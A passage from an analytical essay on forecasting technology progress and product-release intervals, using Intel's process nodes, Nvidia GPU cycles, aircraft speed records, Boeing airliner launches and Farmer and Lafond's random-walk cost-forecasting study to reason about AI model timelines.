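| The same plus Intel 7 | 58, 27, 25, 25 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 12.4 |

The two-year rule goes from slightly the worst of the three rules to clearly the best, with its average error falling by more than half. As with the naming of GPT models, the underlying technology is the same in both rows.

Bohr defined a new generation in 2006 as one with about twice the density of the last. Intel 7 doesn't qualify, since its advertised gain was 10 to 15 percent more performance per watt. Intel 4 does, with roughly double the density of Intel 7 for its high-performance circuits, according to Intel (2024). Intel 3 was an improved Intel 4, and Intel described 18A as a refinement of 20A. By this definition, the five nodes in four years amounted to two new generations, which is the old two-year pace.

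Intel claims that 18A is only about 30 percent denser than Intel 3, well short of the doubling that the density test requires. The first table includes 18A because it introduced Intel's first new type of transistor in more than a decade and a new way of supplying power from the back of the chip. If a doubling were required, Intel 4 would still be Intel's latest full generation, and the current interval would have reached 36 months by December 2026.

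*Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the yield of 18A has reached 70 percent, though Intel's chief executive did not specify which of several measures of yield he meant. The next process, 14A, is due to enter high-volume production in 2028, according to *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026). Counting from January 2026, the two-year rule puts its first products in January 2028, persistence puts them in February 2028, and the mean rule puts them in November 2028. The 80 percent range runs from mid-2027 to autumn 2030 now that the series includes two very long intervals. Intel's finance chief says that defects in 14A are falling at a rate the company has not seen since 22 nm, according to *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* (Tom's Hardware). This is encouraging, but Intel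 made a similar comparison about its 10 nm pilot lines in early 2015.

### Nvidia's change to a yearly cycle

Intel's almost five years on 10 nm were unplanned, but Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, changed its pace deliberately. It had introduced a new chip design about every two years, with Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA will now release new GPU architecture every year*. In June 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a "one-year rhythm", with Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and a new platform, Rubin, in 2026 (King and Savov, 2024).

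Measured in whole years, the old series has two intervals of two years each. Persistence, the mean rule and the trend rule all forecast another two years, and because the intervals are identical, the formula for a prediction interval gives a range of zero width. Analyzing the launch dates could not have revealed the change, but it was in the news in June 2024.

An announcement like this is more credible from Nvidia than it would have been from Intel in 2015. Intel's schedule depended on getting its own manufacturing process to work, whereas Nvidia leaves manufacturing to TSMC and can sell an improved version of a design in the years between new ones. That freedom also makes it less clear what Nvidia changed. TechSpot expected major design changes to keep coming every two years, with enhancements in between. If only new designs count, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026 are still two years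 apart, and the simple rules were right.

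## Aircraft speed and new Boeing airliners

Aviation has both a performance trend and a series of product launches. The aircraft speed record rose for about sixty years and then stopped, as clock speeds later did. Boeing launched its new airliners a few years apart at first, and later more than a decade apart.

### Speed records from 1903 to 1976

| Year | Record holder | Speed (mph) | Airliner of about that time | Cruising speed (mph) |
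|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | 31 | – | – |
| 1913 | Deperdussin | 127 | – | – |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | 267 | – | – |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | 441 | DC-3 (1936) | about 200 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | 606 | DC-6 (1947) | about 310 |
| 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | 822 | Boeing 707 (1958) | about 575 |
| 1965 | YF-12A | 2,070 | Boeing 747 (1970) | about 580 |
| 1976 | SR-71 Blackbird | 2,193 | Concorde (1976) | about 1,350 |

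The first figure is the Wright brothers' own estimate, and the others are official records. Nobody has beaten the SR-71's record in the fifty years since. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, cruises at about 565 mph.

The airspeed record rose unevenly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that it grew by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955. In March 1956 the British Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,132 mph, a jump equal to 19 years of progress at the old rate. With that jump included, the record grew by 129 mph a year up to 1965. A forecaster who extended the old rate in 1955 would have predicted just under 1,000 mph for 1965, less than half the actual record.

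Extending the newer, faster rate from 1965 would have failed in the opposite direction. The table compares it with three other curves.

| Forecast | Record in 1976 (mph) | Record in 2026 (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 2,070 | 2,070 |
| Straight line, 129 mph a year | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| S-curve with a ceiling at orbital speed | 3,800 | 15,300 |
| Constant percentage growth since 1945 | 4,200 | 100,000 |
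| Actual record | 2,193 | 2,193 |

Forecasting manuals of the 1970s used an S-curve for the speed of US combat aircraft as an example. The curve gives speed in mph as 17,400/(1 + 140e^(−0.0652x)), where x is the number of years since 1920 and 17,400 mph is the speed of a low orbit. It matches the records of the late 1950s well. But the ceiling was set by physics, and air forces stopped paying for more speed long before they came near it. A forecaster who knows that growth must end still has to work out which limit will apply first.

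### Forecasts that extended the curve

The US Air Force's research office drew a speed curve in 1953 to persuade people that space flight was coming. According to the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), officers used it to predict that a craft would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, shortly afterwards. Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe passed escape velocity in January 1959.

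This was an impressive forecast, though Stine reported it only after it had come true. It worked because the curve covered several kinds of vehicle. Trains got faster and levelled off, then aeroplanes did the same, and each time a new invention took over. Forecasters call the line that joins the tops of the curves for each kind of vehicle an envelope curve. Stine found that this line bent upwards even on logarithmic paper, and concluded that people would travel at "near-infinite speeds" by 1982, or perhaps sooner. The fastest crewed flight up to 1982 was Apollo 10's return from the Moon in 1969, at about 24,800 mph.

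The writer Damien Broderick described Stine's trends as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories" (Broderick, 1997, *STINE*). Stine's speed curve started in 30,000 BC, but anyone forecasting the next vehicle could use only a handful of earlier switches, from walking to horses and then to ships, trains, aeroplanes and rockets.

Stine thought ordinary people expect a trend to level off from the present, scientists extend it in a straight line, and both are far too cautious. For aircraft after 1965, the ordinary person's forecast was the most accurate in the table above.

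Forecasts for airliners went wrong in much the same way. In the early 1970s, the industry magazine Aerospace described a possible airliner three times as fast as Concorde. Broderick quotes a 1973 forecast that planes in the late 1980s would be able to fly anywhere on Earth in under 40 minutes. According to Business Jet Traveler (2018), a NASA outlook gave 1995 as the target date for a second generation of supersonic airliners. Airlines have never flown any of these aircraft.

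Other forecasts were far too low. The aircraft designer Nevil Shute Norway wrote in 1929 that the ultimate airliner would fly at 130 mph and would be built in about 1980 (Haigh, *Jet setting*). The DC-3 exceeded that speed within seven years. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, predicted that the fleet's average speed would stay close to 500 knots (575 mph) for the next 50 years because of physical limits and cost. That prediction has been right so far, more than halfway through the period.

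It may also help to forecast how the best designs advance rather than the average trend. Inman, Anderson and Harmon, in *U.S. Fighter Jet Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, used fighters introduced up to 1960 to predict when later ones would first fly. A method that tracks the best designs predicted those dates better than an ordinary regression, which fits a line through all the designs.

### Why airliners stayed below the speed of sound

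Extrapolating from earlier airliners would have predicted the speed of the fastest airliner in 1976 almost perfectly, but not the speed at which most passengers flew. Cruising speed rose from about 200 mph with the DC-3 to 575 mph with the 707, 22 years later. The same growth rate gives 1,360 mph for 1976, when Concorde entered service at about 1,350 mph. But only 14 Concordes ever carried paying passengers, and nearly everyone else in 1976 flew at the speed of a 707. The two airlines that flew Concorde retired it in 2003.

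Flying faster than sound is expensive. At cruising altitude, sound travels at about 660 mph. As an aircraft approaches that speed, the air flowing over its wings becomes supersonic in places and forms shock waves, which sharply increase drag. Airliners therefore cruise at about 85 percent of the speed of sound, just below the point where the extra drag becomes severe.

A short calculation shows what it costs to go past that point. In level flight, an aircraft of weight W needs a thrust of W divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. If its engines burn c pounds of fuel an hour for each pound of thrust, and it flies at speed V, then

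fuel per mile = W × c / (V × L/D)

An early 747 had a lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) of about 17, flew at 580 mph and had a specific fuel consumption (c) of about 0.6. For Concorde the figures were roughly 7, 1,350 mph and 1.2. Concorde covered each mile in less than half the time, but its lower L/D and higher c more than cancelled this out, so it burned about 2.1 times as much fuel per mile for each pound of aircraft. It also weighed about 4,100 pounds per seat at take-off, against 2,100 for the 747, so it burned about four times as much fuel per mile for each seat.

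Noise restricted the market further. A supersonic aircraft trails a shock wave that people beneath its path hear as a boom. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which left mainly ocean routes. (In June 2025 the president ordered the regulator to repeal the ban.) Pan Am and TWA had already dropped their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, months before the oil crisis made it far more expensive to fuel. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought Concorde.

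Faster flight was still possible. The X-15 rocket plane flew at 4,519 mph in 1967, the SR-71 stayed in use until 1999, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached 6,755 mph in 2004. Concorde's record from New York to London is just under 2 hours 53 minutes. A British Airways 747 helped by a storm's tailwind took 4 hours 56 minutes, then the fastest crossing by a subsonic airliner, according to AirlineRatings' *British Airways 747 sets New York-London subsonic record*. A forecaster in 1970 who was right about the technology could still have been wrong about how people would travel for the next half-century.

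Airliners also kept improving in ways that a speed curve leaves out. Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, measure an airliner's productivity as its speed times its number of seats. The jets of the 1960s carried up to 170 passengers at 575 mph. The first 747s carried at least 350 at 580 mph, so productivity at least doubled while speed rose by 1 percent.

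### Boeing's launches and the simple rules

Boeing has introduced seven generations of jet airliner, counting the 757 and 767 as one because the company developed them together and they entered service less than four months apart. The dates are for the first passenger flights. The errors in the second table are based on exact dates, so some differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded intervals.

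| Airliner | Entry into service | Years since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 707 | October 1958 | – |
| 727 | February 1964 | 5.3 |
| 737 | February 1968 | 4.0 |
| 747 | January 1970 | 1.9 |
| 767 (and 757) | September 1982 (January 1983) | 12.6 |
| 777 | June 1995 | 12.7 |
| 787 | October 2011 | 16.4 |

| Airliner | Actual interval | Persistence | Mean | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 | 4.0 | 5.3 (+1.2) | 5.3 (+1.2) | – |
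| 747 | 1.9 | 4.0 (+2.1) | 4.6 (+2.7) | 3.1 (+1.1) |
| 767 | 12.6 | 1.9 (−10.7) | 3.7 (−8.9) | 1.2 (−11.4) |
| 777 | 12.7 | 12.6 (−0.1) | 6.0 (−6.8) | 16.9 (+4.2) |
| 787 | 16.4 | 12.7 (−3.6) | 7.3 (−9.1) | 15.9 (−0.5) |
| Average error, last four | | 4.1 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

By January 1970 the intervals between new Boeing airliners had been shrinking, and the trend rule predicted another new airliner by spring 1971. All three rules missed the 767 by about nine years or more. The persistence rule then predicted the 777 to within two months, while the mean rule stayed inaccurate because it still averaged in the short intervals of the 1960s.

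A prediction interval would have been more useful here than it was for Intel's 10 nm process. In 1970, the formula with logarithms would have given an 80 percent range of 1.1 to 10.6 years for the wait, and the 767 arrived two years after that range ended. The formula would have put the chance of a wait at least that long at about 8 percent, compared with 0.6 percent in Intel's case, because Boeing's early intervals were irregular and the formula therefore allowed for more variation.

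The persistence forecast for the 777 is nearly perfect only if the 757 is not counted as a separate generation. If it is, the last interval before the 777 is under four months, and the forecast for the next new airliner becomes April 1983, which is 12 years too early.

### What changed after the 747

Each interval has two parts, the wait before Boeing commits to a new design and the time it takes to develop it. The table separates them, taking the launch as the date of the first big order. (Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

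| Airliner | Launch | Years from previous entry into service to launch | Years from launch to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 727 | December 1960 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 737 | February 1965 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 747 | April 1966 | −1.8 | 3.8 |
| 767 | July 1978 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 777 | October 1990 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| 787 | April 2004 | 8.9 | 7.5 |

The minus sign means that Boeing launched the 747 almost two years before the 737 entered service, so the 1.9-year interval came from overlapping projects. After the 747, development took only a few months longer, but Boeing waited eight and a half years before starting again. It waited about as long before each of the next two generations. The intervals grew around 1970 almost entirely because Boeing became less willing to start new projects.

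Money is the most convincing reason. The cost of the 747 brought Boeing close to bankruptcy just as a recession cut airline orders, and the company shed more than half of its workforce around Seattle. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in March 1971. After that, a failed new design could have ruined the company.

Boeing could also improve the aircraft it already had. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* explains that the high cost of new aircraft led manufacturers to adapt existing designs for more payload and range. Boeing brought out new versions of the 737 in 1984 and 1998, and of the 747 in 1989. Adapting a design is cheaper and less risky than starting a new one, but it may bring smaller gains. *Measuring Technological Change* (Alexander and Nelson, 1972) found that in nine of ten cases, improved versions of an aircraft engine advanced more slowly than the trend for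 new engines. Engineers can't take full advantage of new techniques in a design they have already built.

Deregulation, which people sometimes blame for the gaps, may have lengthened the later ones, but it cannot explain the first. Congress passed the law in October 1978, three months after Boeing had launched the 767. Until 1978 a federal board controlled American air fares, so airlines competed by offering newer and better aircraft. Once they could compete on price, an old airliner that was already paid for became more attractive.

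A forecaster in 1970 could have known about the debts, the recession and the lost orders. These were good grounds for expecting a longer wait, although probably not for predicting that it would last until 1982.

### The delays to the 787 and 777X

With the 787, development itself took longer than planned. Boeing had planned to deliver the first one in May 2008, 12.9 years after the 777 entered service, and the persistence rule gave March 2008. Both dates were more than three years too early. Boeing had asked suppliers around the world to build large finished sections, and many arrived incomplete. It then had to strengthen the joint between the wings and the body.

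| Date of forecast | First 787 delivery promised for | Months late |
|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | 2008, later May 2008 | 40 |
| October 2007 | end of 2008 | 33 |
| January 2008 | early 2009 | 30 |
| April 2008 | third quarter of 2009 | 24 |
| December 2008 | first quarter of 2010 | 18 |
| August 2009 | fourth quarter of 2010 | 9 |
| January 2011 | third quarter of 2011 | 0 |

The delay also changed which rule looks best. If the 787 had arrived on time, persistence would have missed by about two months and the trend rule by three years. Because supplier problems delayed it, the trend rule was within half a year and persistence missed by 3.6 years.

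The 777X, an enlarged 777 with new wings and engines, is later still. Boeing launched it in November 2013 and planned to deliver the first one in 2020. Engine problems, the pandemic and closer regulatory scrutiny after two 737 MAX crashes pushed that back to 2021, then 2022, late 2023, 2025, 2026 and 2027. For much of that time, Boeing has expected the first delivery in roughly one to three years.

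By June 2026 Boeing planned to start delivering the 777X to Lufthansa in 2027, seven years late, according to *Boeing: 777X-Zulassung in entscheidender Phase* (2026), from the German news site aero.de. ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27* reports that the airline's first aircraft is due in the second quarter. On 16 September Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that some tests might slip into 2027, according to *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026). *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* reports that this is because the engines had not yet been certified. Emirates, another customer, does not expect its first 777X until the end of 2027, according to *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*.

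A forecaster should treat these delays separately from the gaps between programme launches. Once a company has launched a project, the best evidence of when it will finish is the project's schedule, its test results and how late the company's earlier projects were. The gaps between launches are weak evidence of whether an engine will pass its tests. Before launch, there is no schedule to correct, and the forecaster has to judge whether the company wants to build the airliner at all.

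How accurate each rule looks for Boeing's next generation depends on what counts as one. Counting from October 2011, the mean rule gave August 2020, which has passed. Persistence gives March 2028, and the trend rule gives May 2032. If the 777X counts and arrives in mid-2027, persistence will be off by less than a year. If only an all-new design counts, even one launched in January 2027 would not enter service until mid-2034 if it took as long as the 787. That would be more than six years after persistence's date and two years after the trend rule's.

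### Whether airliners are a fair comparison for AI

Regulators must approve every airliner design before it carries passengers, which can take years, as it has for the 777X. AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready, although the US government's order to withdraw Claude Fable 5 shows that this is no longer entirely true. Airlines also keep an aircraft for decades, so a new one has to be much better to be worth buying, whereas AI users can switch models in a day. Both differences suggest that new generations should come faster in AI than in airliners, and that a 12-year gap between AI generations would be very surprising.

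The limit on speed was also unusually clear. Engineers knew the speed at which drag would rise sharply long before the 707 flew close to it. Nobody has identified a similar limit for AI. The obvious constraints are money, chips and electricity, and companies can still get more of all three.

The value of further progress may differ even more between aircraft and AI. A 3,450-mile flight takes six hours at 575 mph. Doubling the speed saves three hours, and doubling it again saves only an hour and a half, while the time spent at airports stays the same. AI ability need not have such diminishing returns. A model that can finish a week's work unaided may be worth far more than five times as much as one that can finish a day's, because nobody has to supervise the steps in between. For some everyday uses, though, existing models may already be good enough, as the 707 was for passengers.

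The industries are otherwise alike. Both have a few leading firms and rising development costs, and in both the best technology is not always public. AI companies have unreleased models, and a German rocket plane secretly reached 624 mph in 1941, a speed the official record did not clearly pass until August 1947.

Competition can also delay a new generation. In 2011 Boeing was considering an all-new small airliner to replace the 737. Then Airbus began to win large orders for the A320neo, an existing design with new engines, and American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, was among the buyers. Boeing could not wait, so it put off the new design and fitted the 737 with new engines too, which got a product to customers sooner. The result, the 737 MAX, entered service in 2017. An AI company under similar pressure might release more updates like GPT-5.1 to 5.6 and take longer over the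 next full generation.

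## Forecasting 53 technologies from five yearly changes

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) scored a single rule on a whole set of technologies, rather than on an individual case such as Moore's law, Intel's processes or Boeing's airliners. They started with yearly cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene, beer and milk. They chose the records mainly for their availability, and many of the chemical ones stop around 1970 because they come from a book published in 1972.

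Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, petrol, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14 percent a year. For each past year, they used only the six most recent years of a technology's costs to forecast its cost in every later year, up to 20 years ahead. Six years of costs give five yearly changes, as many as there are GPT release intervals. They call this number "admittedly very small", but a short window leaves more years to forecast, and it gave them 6,391 forecasts to score.

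### Shocks that last and shocks that fade

Their rule is the trend rule applied to cost: the cost will keep falling by the same factor each year, starting from its latest value. The model behind it is a random walk with drift,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n(t) is that year's random shock. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, is the technology's volatility. With a drift of −0.10, the cost falls by about 10 percent in a typical year.

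The more traditional model is a straight line with temporary noise, y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t). It looks similar to the random walk on a chart, but the two differ in how long the effect of a shock lasts. Suppose a shortage of materials makes solar panels 20 percent more expensive than expected this year. In the straight-line model, the shortage doesn't affect next year's cost, which should be back near the line. In the random walk, next year's change starts from the higher cost, so panels stay 20 percent more expensive than they would have been until other shocks happen to offset the difference.

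*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses straight lines to forecast costs, including the cost of solar electricity. That cost had risen in the years before the data ended in 2009, so the last point was well above the line. The forecast for the following year therefore drops sharply, back to the line.

Lasting shocks make the distant future harder to predict because they add up. Even if a forecaster knew the random walk's drift exactly, the typical error after ten years would be √10, or about 3.2, times as large as after one. Under the straight-line model, a forecaster who knew the line exactly would make errors of the same typical size at every horizon.

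Most of the series are too short for the standard statistical tests that distinguish the two models. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports several checks on 51 of the technologies, using production figures as well as costs. These checks also generally favoured modelling yearly changes rather than levels.

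### Why the error grows faster than the horizon

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. This estimate depends only on the first and last values in the window, as with the trend rule for release intervals. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Each of the τ future shocks has variance K², and they are independent, so together they contribute τK². The estimated drift is also wrong by some amount, because it is an average of m noisy changes. The variance of that average is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so the second contribution is τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances add up to

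K² × A, where A = τ + τ²/m

For a forecast one year ahead, A is 1 + 1/m, the same factor as in the range for GPT-7. The two contributions are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend.

K is also unknown, so the forecaster estimates it from the same m changes. The error divided by (estimated K × √A) then follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This holds for any technology and any horizon, so Farmer and Lafond could pool the errors from forecasting milk two years ahead with those from forecasting transistors fifteen years ahead and compare them with a single curve.

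The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is A × (m − 1)/(m − 3). Estimating the volatility therefore doubles the expected squared error with five changes and triples it with four. With three or fewer, it is not finite, because a very short series sometimes looks smooth by chance, which makes the estimated K close to zero and the actual error very large by comparison. Three changes are still enough to calculate a 95 percent range, but the range is very wide.

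### Transistors ten years ahead

Over 38 years of data, the cost of a transistor had a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. Suppose a forecaster sees only five yearly changes, which happen to give the same values. The central forecast for ten years ahead is a fall of e⁵, or 148-fold. A is 10 + 100/5 = 30, and the multiplier for a 95 percent range with four degrees of freedom is 2.776. The range extends 2.776 × 0.24 × √30 = 3.65 on either side in logarithms, or a factor of about 38. It runs from a 3.9-fold fall in cost to a 5,700-fold fall.

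The next table shows how much of this comes from having so few data.

| What the forecaster knows exactly | Factor either way | 95 percent range for the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drift and volatility | 4.4 | 34-fold to 660-fold |
| Drift only | 8.2 | 18-fold to 1,200-fold |
| Volatility only | 13 | 11-fold to 2,000-fold |
| Neither | 38 | 3.9-fold to 5,700-fold |

The first row is the best forecast this model allows, because the future shocks haven't happened yet. With all 37 yearly changes instead of five, and the same estimates, the range would be 26-fold to 840-fold, which is most of the way from the five-change range to the first row.

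The range also widens quickly with the horizon.

| Years ahead | A | Share of A from the uncertain trend | Central forecast | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 17 percent | 1.6-fold fall | 26 percent rise to 3.4-fold fall |
| 5 | 10 | 50 percent | 12-fold fall | 1.5-fold to 100-fold fall |
| 10 | 30 | 67 percent | 148-fold fall | 3.9-fold to 5,700-fold fall |
| 20 | 100 | 80 percent | 22,000-fold fall | 28-fold to 17-million-fold fall |

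People who forecast AI usually want a date, so it helps to ask when the cost will have fallen 148-fold. The central estimate is ten years. The formula gives a 2.5 percent chance that the cost will be that low after about five and a half years, and a 97.5 percent chance after about 28 years. The range extends much further on the late side because a slow trend takes far longer to reach the target, and five yearly changes are too few to rule out a slow trend.

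### How the 6,391 forecasts turned out

At horizons from one to 20 years, the average squared error grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the formula predicted. But squared errors were about twice as large as predicted throughout, so a typical error was about 1.4 times as large as expected.

Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, the tendency of a good year to follow another good year. In their model, a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next. Because the shocks then reinforce one another, five consecutive changes provide less information about the long-run trend than five independent ones would. Some of this carry-over may come from the records, since averaging prices over each year creates autocorrelation even when the underlying process has none.

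With θ = 0.63 the predicted errors match the actual ones closely at nearly all horizons. They are slightly too small for one and two years ahead, though still within the range that chance would explain. The scaled errors also follow the predicted t distribution about as well as they should if the model were true. In the transistor example, this correction raises the factor from 38 to about 115, so the 95 percent range runs from a 1.3-fold fall to a 17,000-fold one. (The corrected formula is only approximate for such short windows.)

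The value of 0.63 is somewhat suspect because Farmer and Lafond chose it to make the errors match. The autocorrelation they measured in the individual series averages only about 0.25, a value that their test of the error distribution rejects. They point out that short series give poor estimates of autocorrelation, but the higher value may also compensate for something else, such as trends that changed. Lafond and colleagues say they included the same adjustment partly to raise the theoretical errors to the level of the observed ones. The adjustment is therefore a reasonable safety margin for a forecaster, even if nobody is sure what it represents, but it improves the central forecast by only a few percent.

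The match in the shape of the curve is better evidence, because a single adjustable number had to fit 20 horizons at once. The 6,391 forecasts are far from independent, though, because their windows overlap and long series supply most of them. The 79 years of data on milk account for 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by simulating thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure, and found that giving each technology equal weight made no real difference. Removing a random half of the technologies didn't change the pattern either.

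Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall a little less than forecast. There are fewer data at those horizons, so this may not mean much, but we would expect errors in this direction if some trends eventually slow down.

Forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew from four yearly changes to 16, by about as much as they would if the drift were constant. Few of the series are long enough to test longer windows, but the results up to 35 changes look similar. For these technologies, discarding old data to guard against a regime change would usually have made the forecasts worse. Trends broke in several of the series, and the errors include those breaks, but the breaks were not common or large enough to make the forecasts useless. This record is more encouraging than that of Intel's schedule after 2014 or aircraft speed after 1965.

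### Faster technologies were less predictable

Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. Across the sample, volatility was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Milk had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.02, while DNA sequencing, the fastest to improve, had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond suggest that this may be because investors face a trade-off between risk and return, or because rapid progress amplifies fluctuations.

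Part of the pattern may come from how they selected the sample. A volatile technology passes a test for significant improvement only if it improves quickly. Corn, for example, was among the 13 technologies they dropped. It had a volatility of 0.17 but improved by only 0.02 a year, which is far off the fitted line.

Transistors improved unusually steadily for such a fast-moving technology. Their volatility was 0.24, while the fitted line gives 0.40 for a technology improving at 0.50 a year. Using 0.40 in the ten-year example, before any correction for autocorrelation, widens the 95 percent range from a factor of 38 either way to about 440. The range then runs from costs nearly tripling to a 65,000-fold fall. Judging the predictability of fast progress from Moore's law therefore tends to understate the uncertainty.

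### Whether a cleverer rule does better

The trend rule uses time as its only input. The best-known alternative is Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aeroplane costs in the 1930s. Under this law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels, the drop is about 23 percent per doubling. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

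Nagy and colleagues tested six rules on 62 technologies, fitting each rule to the data before a given year and scoring its forecasts for later years.

| Rule | What it predicts cost from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
| Wright with a one-year lag | last year's cumulative production | close to Wright |
| Moore | time | close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
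| Goddard | yearly production | worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | yearly and cumulative production | worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | large, erratic errors |

The two rules at the bottom have an extra adjustable number. The Nordhaus rule fitted past data well but failed on new data, which is the usual sign of overfitting, and Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. They suspect that the rule above it also overfits. With series this short, adding a second explanatory variable tends to make forecasts worse.

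The differences between the other rules are small. For all of them, the square root of the error, measured in powers of ten, starts at about 0.17 and grows by about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast is therefore off by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. These figures look much better than the transistor figures because they are typical errors rather than 95 percent ranges, and because most of the technologies change slowly. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies, such as beer and computer memory, as between rules.

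Wright's and Moore's laws forecast almost equally well because production grew exponentially in most of these industries. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g while cost falls at a steady rate μ, then cost also falls as a power of cumulative production, with exponent μ/g, and both laws describe the same curve. For solar panels, costs fell by 0.121 a year and cumulative production grew by 0.318, which gives an exponent of 0.38, the same as a direct fit of Wright's law.

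Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with random-walk versions of both laws and found that Wright's was only slightly better. Their test also favored Wright's law by using the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Wright's law should be more useful when production suddenly speeds up or slows down, provided that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this, and cite research on technologies that improved a great deal while production hardly grew.

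M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tried adding other kinds of information to their forecasts. They used 1.74 million product records for electronic components to follow the best available performance on 204 measures, such as the clock speed of memory chips. Some of their models used only past best performance, while others also used twenty indicators describing the rest of the market, including how strongly manufacturers competed. The extra indicators did not improve forecasts of the next advance.

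Farmer and Lafond expect better data on research spending or patents to help eventually, and present their method as a benchmark for others to beat. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of the Oxford group's work on such models and sets out a research agenda. The group has since moved on to studying how technologies spread. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts with 90 percent probability that solar panels will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours of energy a year by 2050. The method's developers have tested it on past data, yet the upper end of this range is 16 times the lower. INET Oxford, Lafond's institute, is also planning a programme on how quickly AI capabilities improve and spread.

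### From yearly costs to AI models

To apply the method to AI, a forecaster needs a scale that means the same thing from year to year. Even cost data are imperfect, since a 1970 television is a different product from a 1950 one. The problem is much bigger for AI because models often saturate a benchmark within months, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes. A long series therefore has to link several tests, and an error in the linking looks just like a real change in the pace of progress.

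Such a linked scale allows a hindcast. According to the Rosetta Stone paper, a forecaster extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. This result favors the trend rule, but it is one forecast from one starting date, and Farmer and Lafond needed thousands of forecasts to show that their ranges were about the right width. Pooling many AI benchmarks would not be equivalent to pooling 53 technologies, because most of them test the same models and, as Costa found, much of the record comes from a few sources.

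Farmer and Lafond selected technologies by testing for improvement over each full series, including the years they later forecast. A technology that improved for five years and then stagnated for twenty could have failed the test and dropped out, along with the bad forecasts it would have produced. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data are also biased because they come from published studies of falling costs. AI has improved so far, but a forecaster today cannot check whether it would pass the test in 2045. The method's record is therefore somewhat better than a forecaster should expect for a technology whose future is unknown.

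The best AI models may also advance less smoothly than average costs do. M'Hamdi and Jeong examined 29 performance measures for electronic components and counted a year as an advance when the best performance rose by more than about 26 percent. In 78 percent of cases an advance lasted a single year, and the first year supplied on average 79 percent of the improvement over three years. The 79 percent figure is partly a result of their method, because they started every three-year window with a year picked for its large gain. Still, such jumps make it hard to estimate volatility from five changes. If a technology has a one-in-five chance of a jump each year, a third of all five-year windows contain no jump. The range is then far too narrow, as it was for Intel's 10 nm process. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such extreme shocks in costs, perhaps because industry-wide averages smooth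 them out.

AI releases are also unevenly spaced, but a small change to the formula accounts for this. If capability follows a random walk over time, the best estimate of the drift is the total gain divided by the total number of years, T, and its variance is K²/T. A becomes τ + τ²/T, which does not depend on the number of models, so extra models within the same years do not make the trend more certain. They do improve the estimate of the volatility and help average out errors in the scores.

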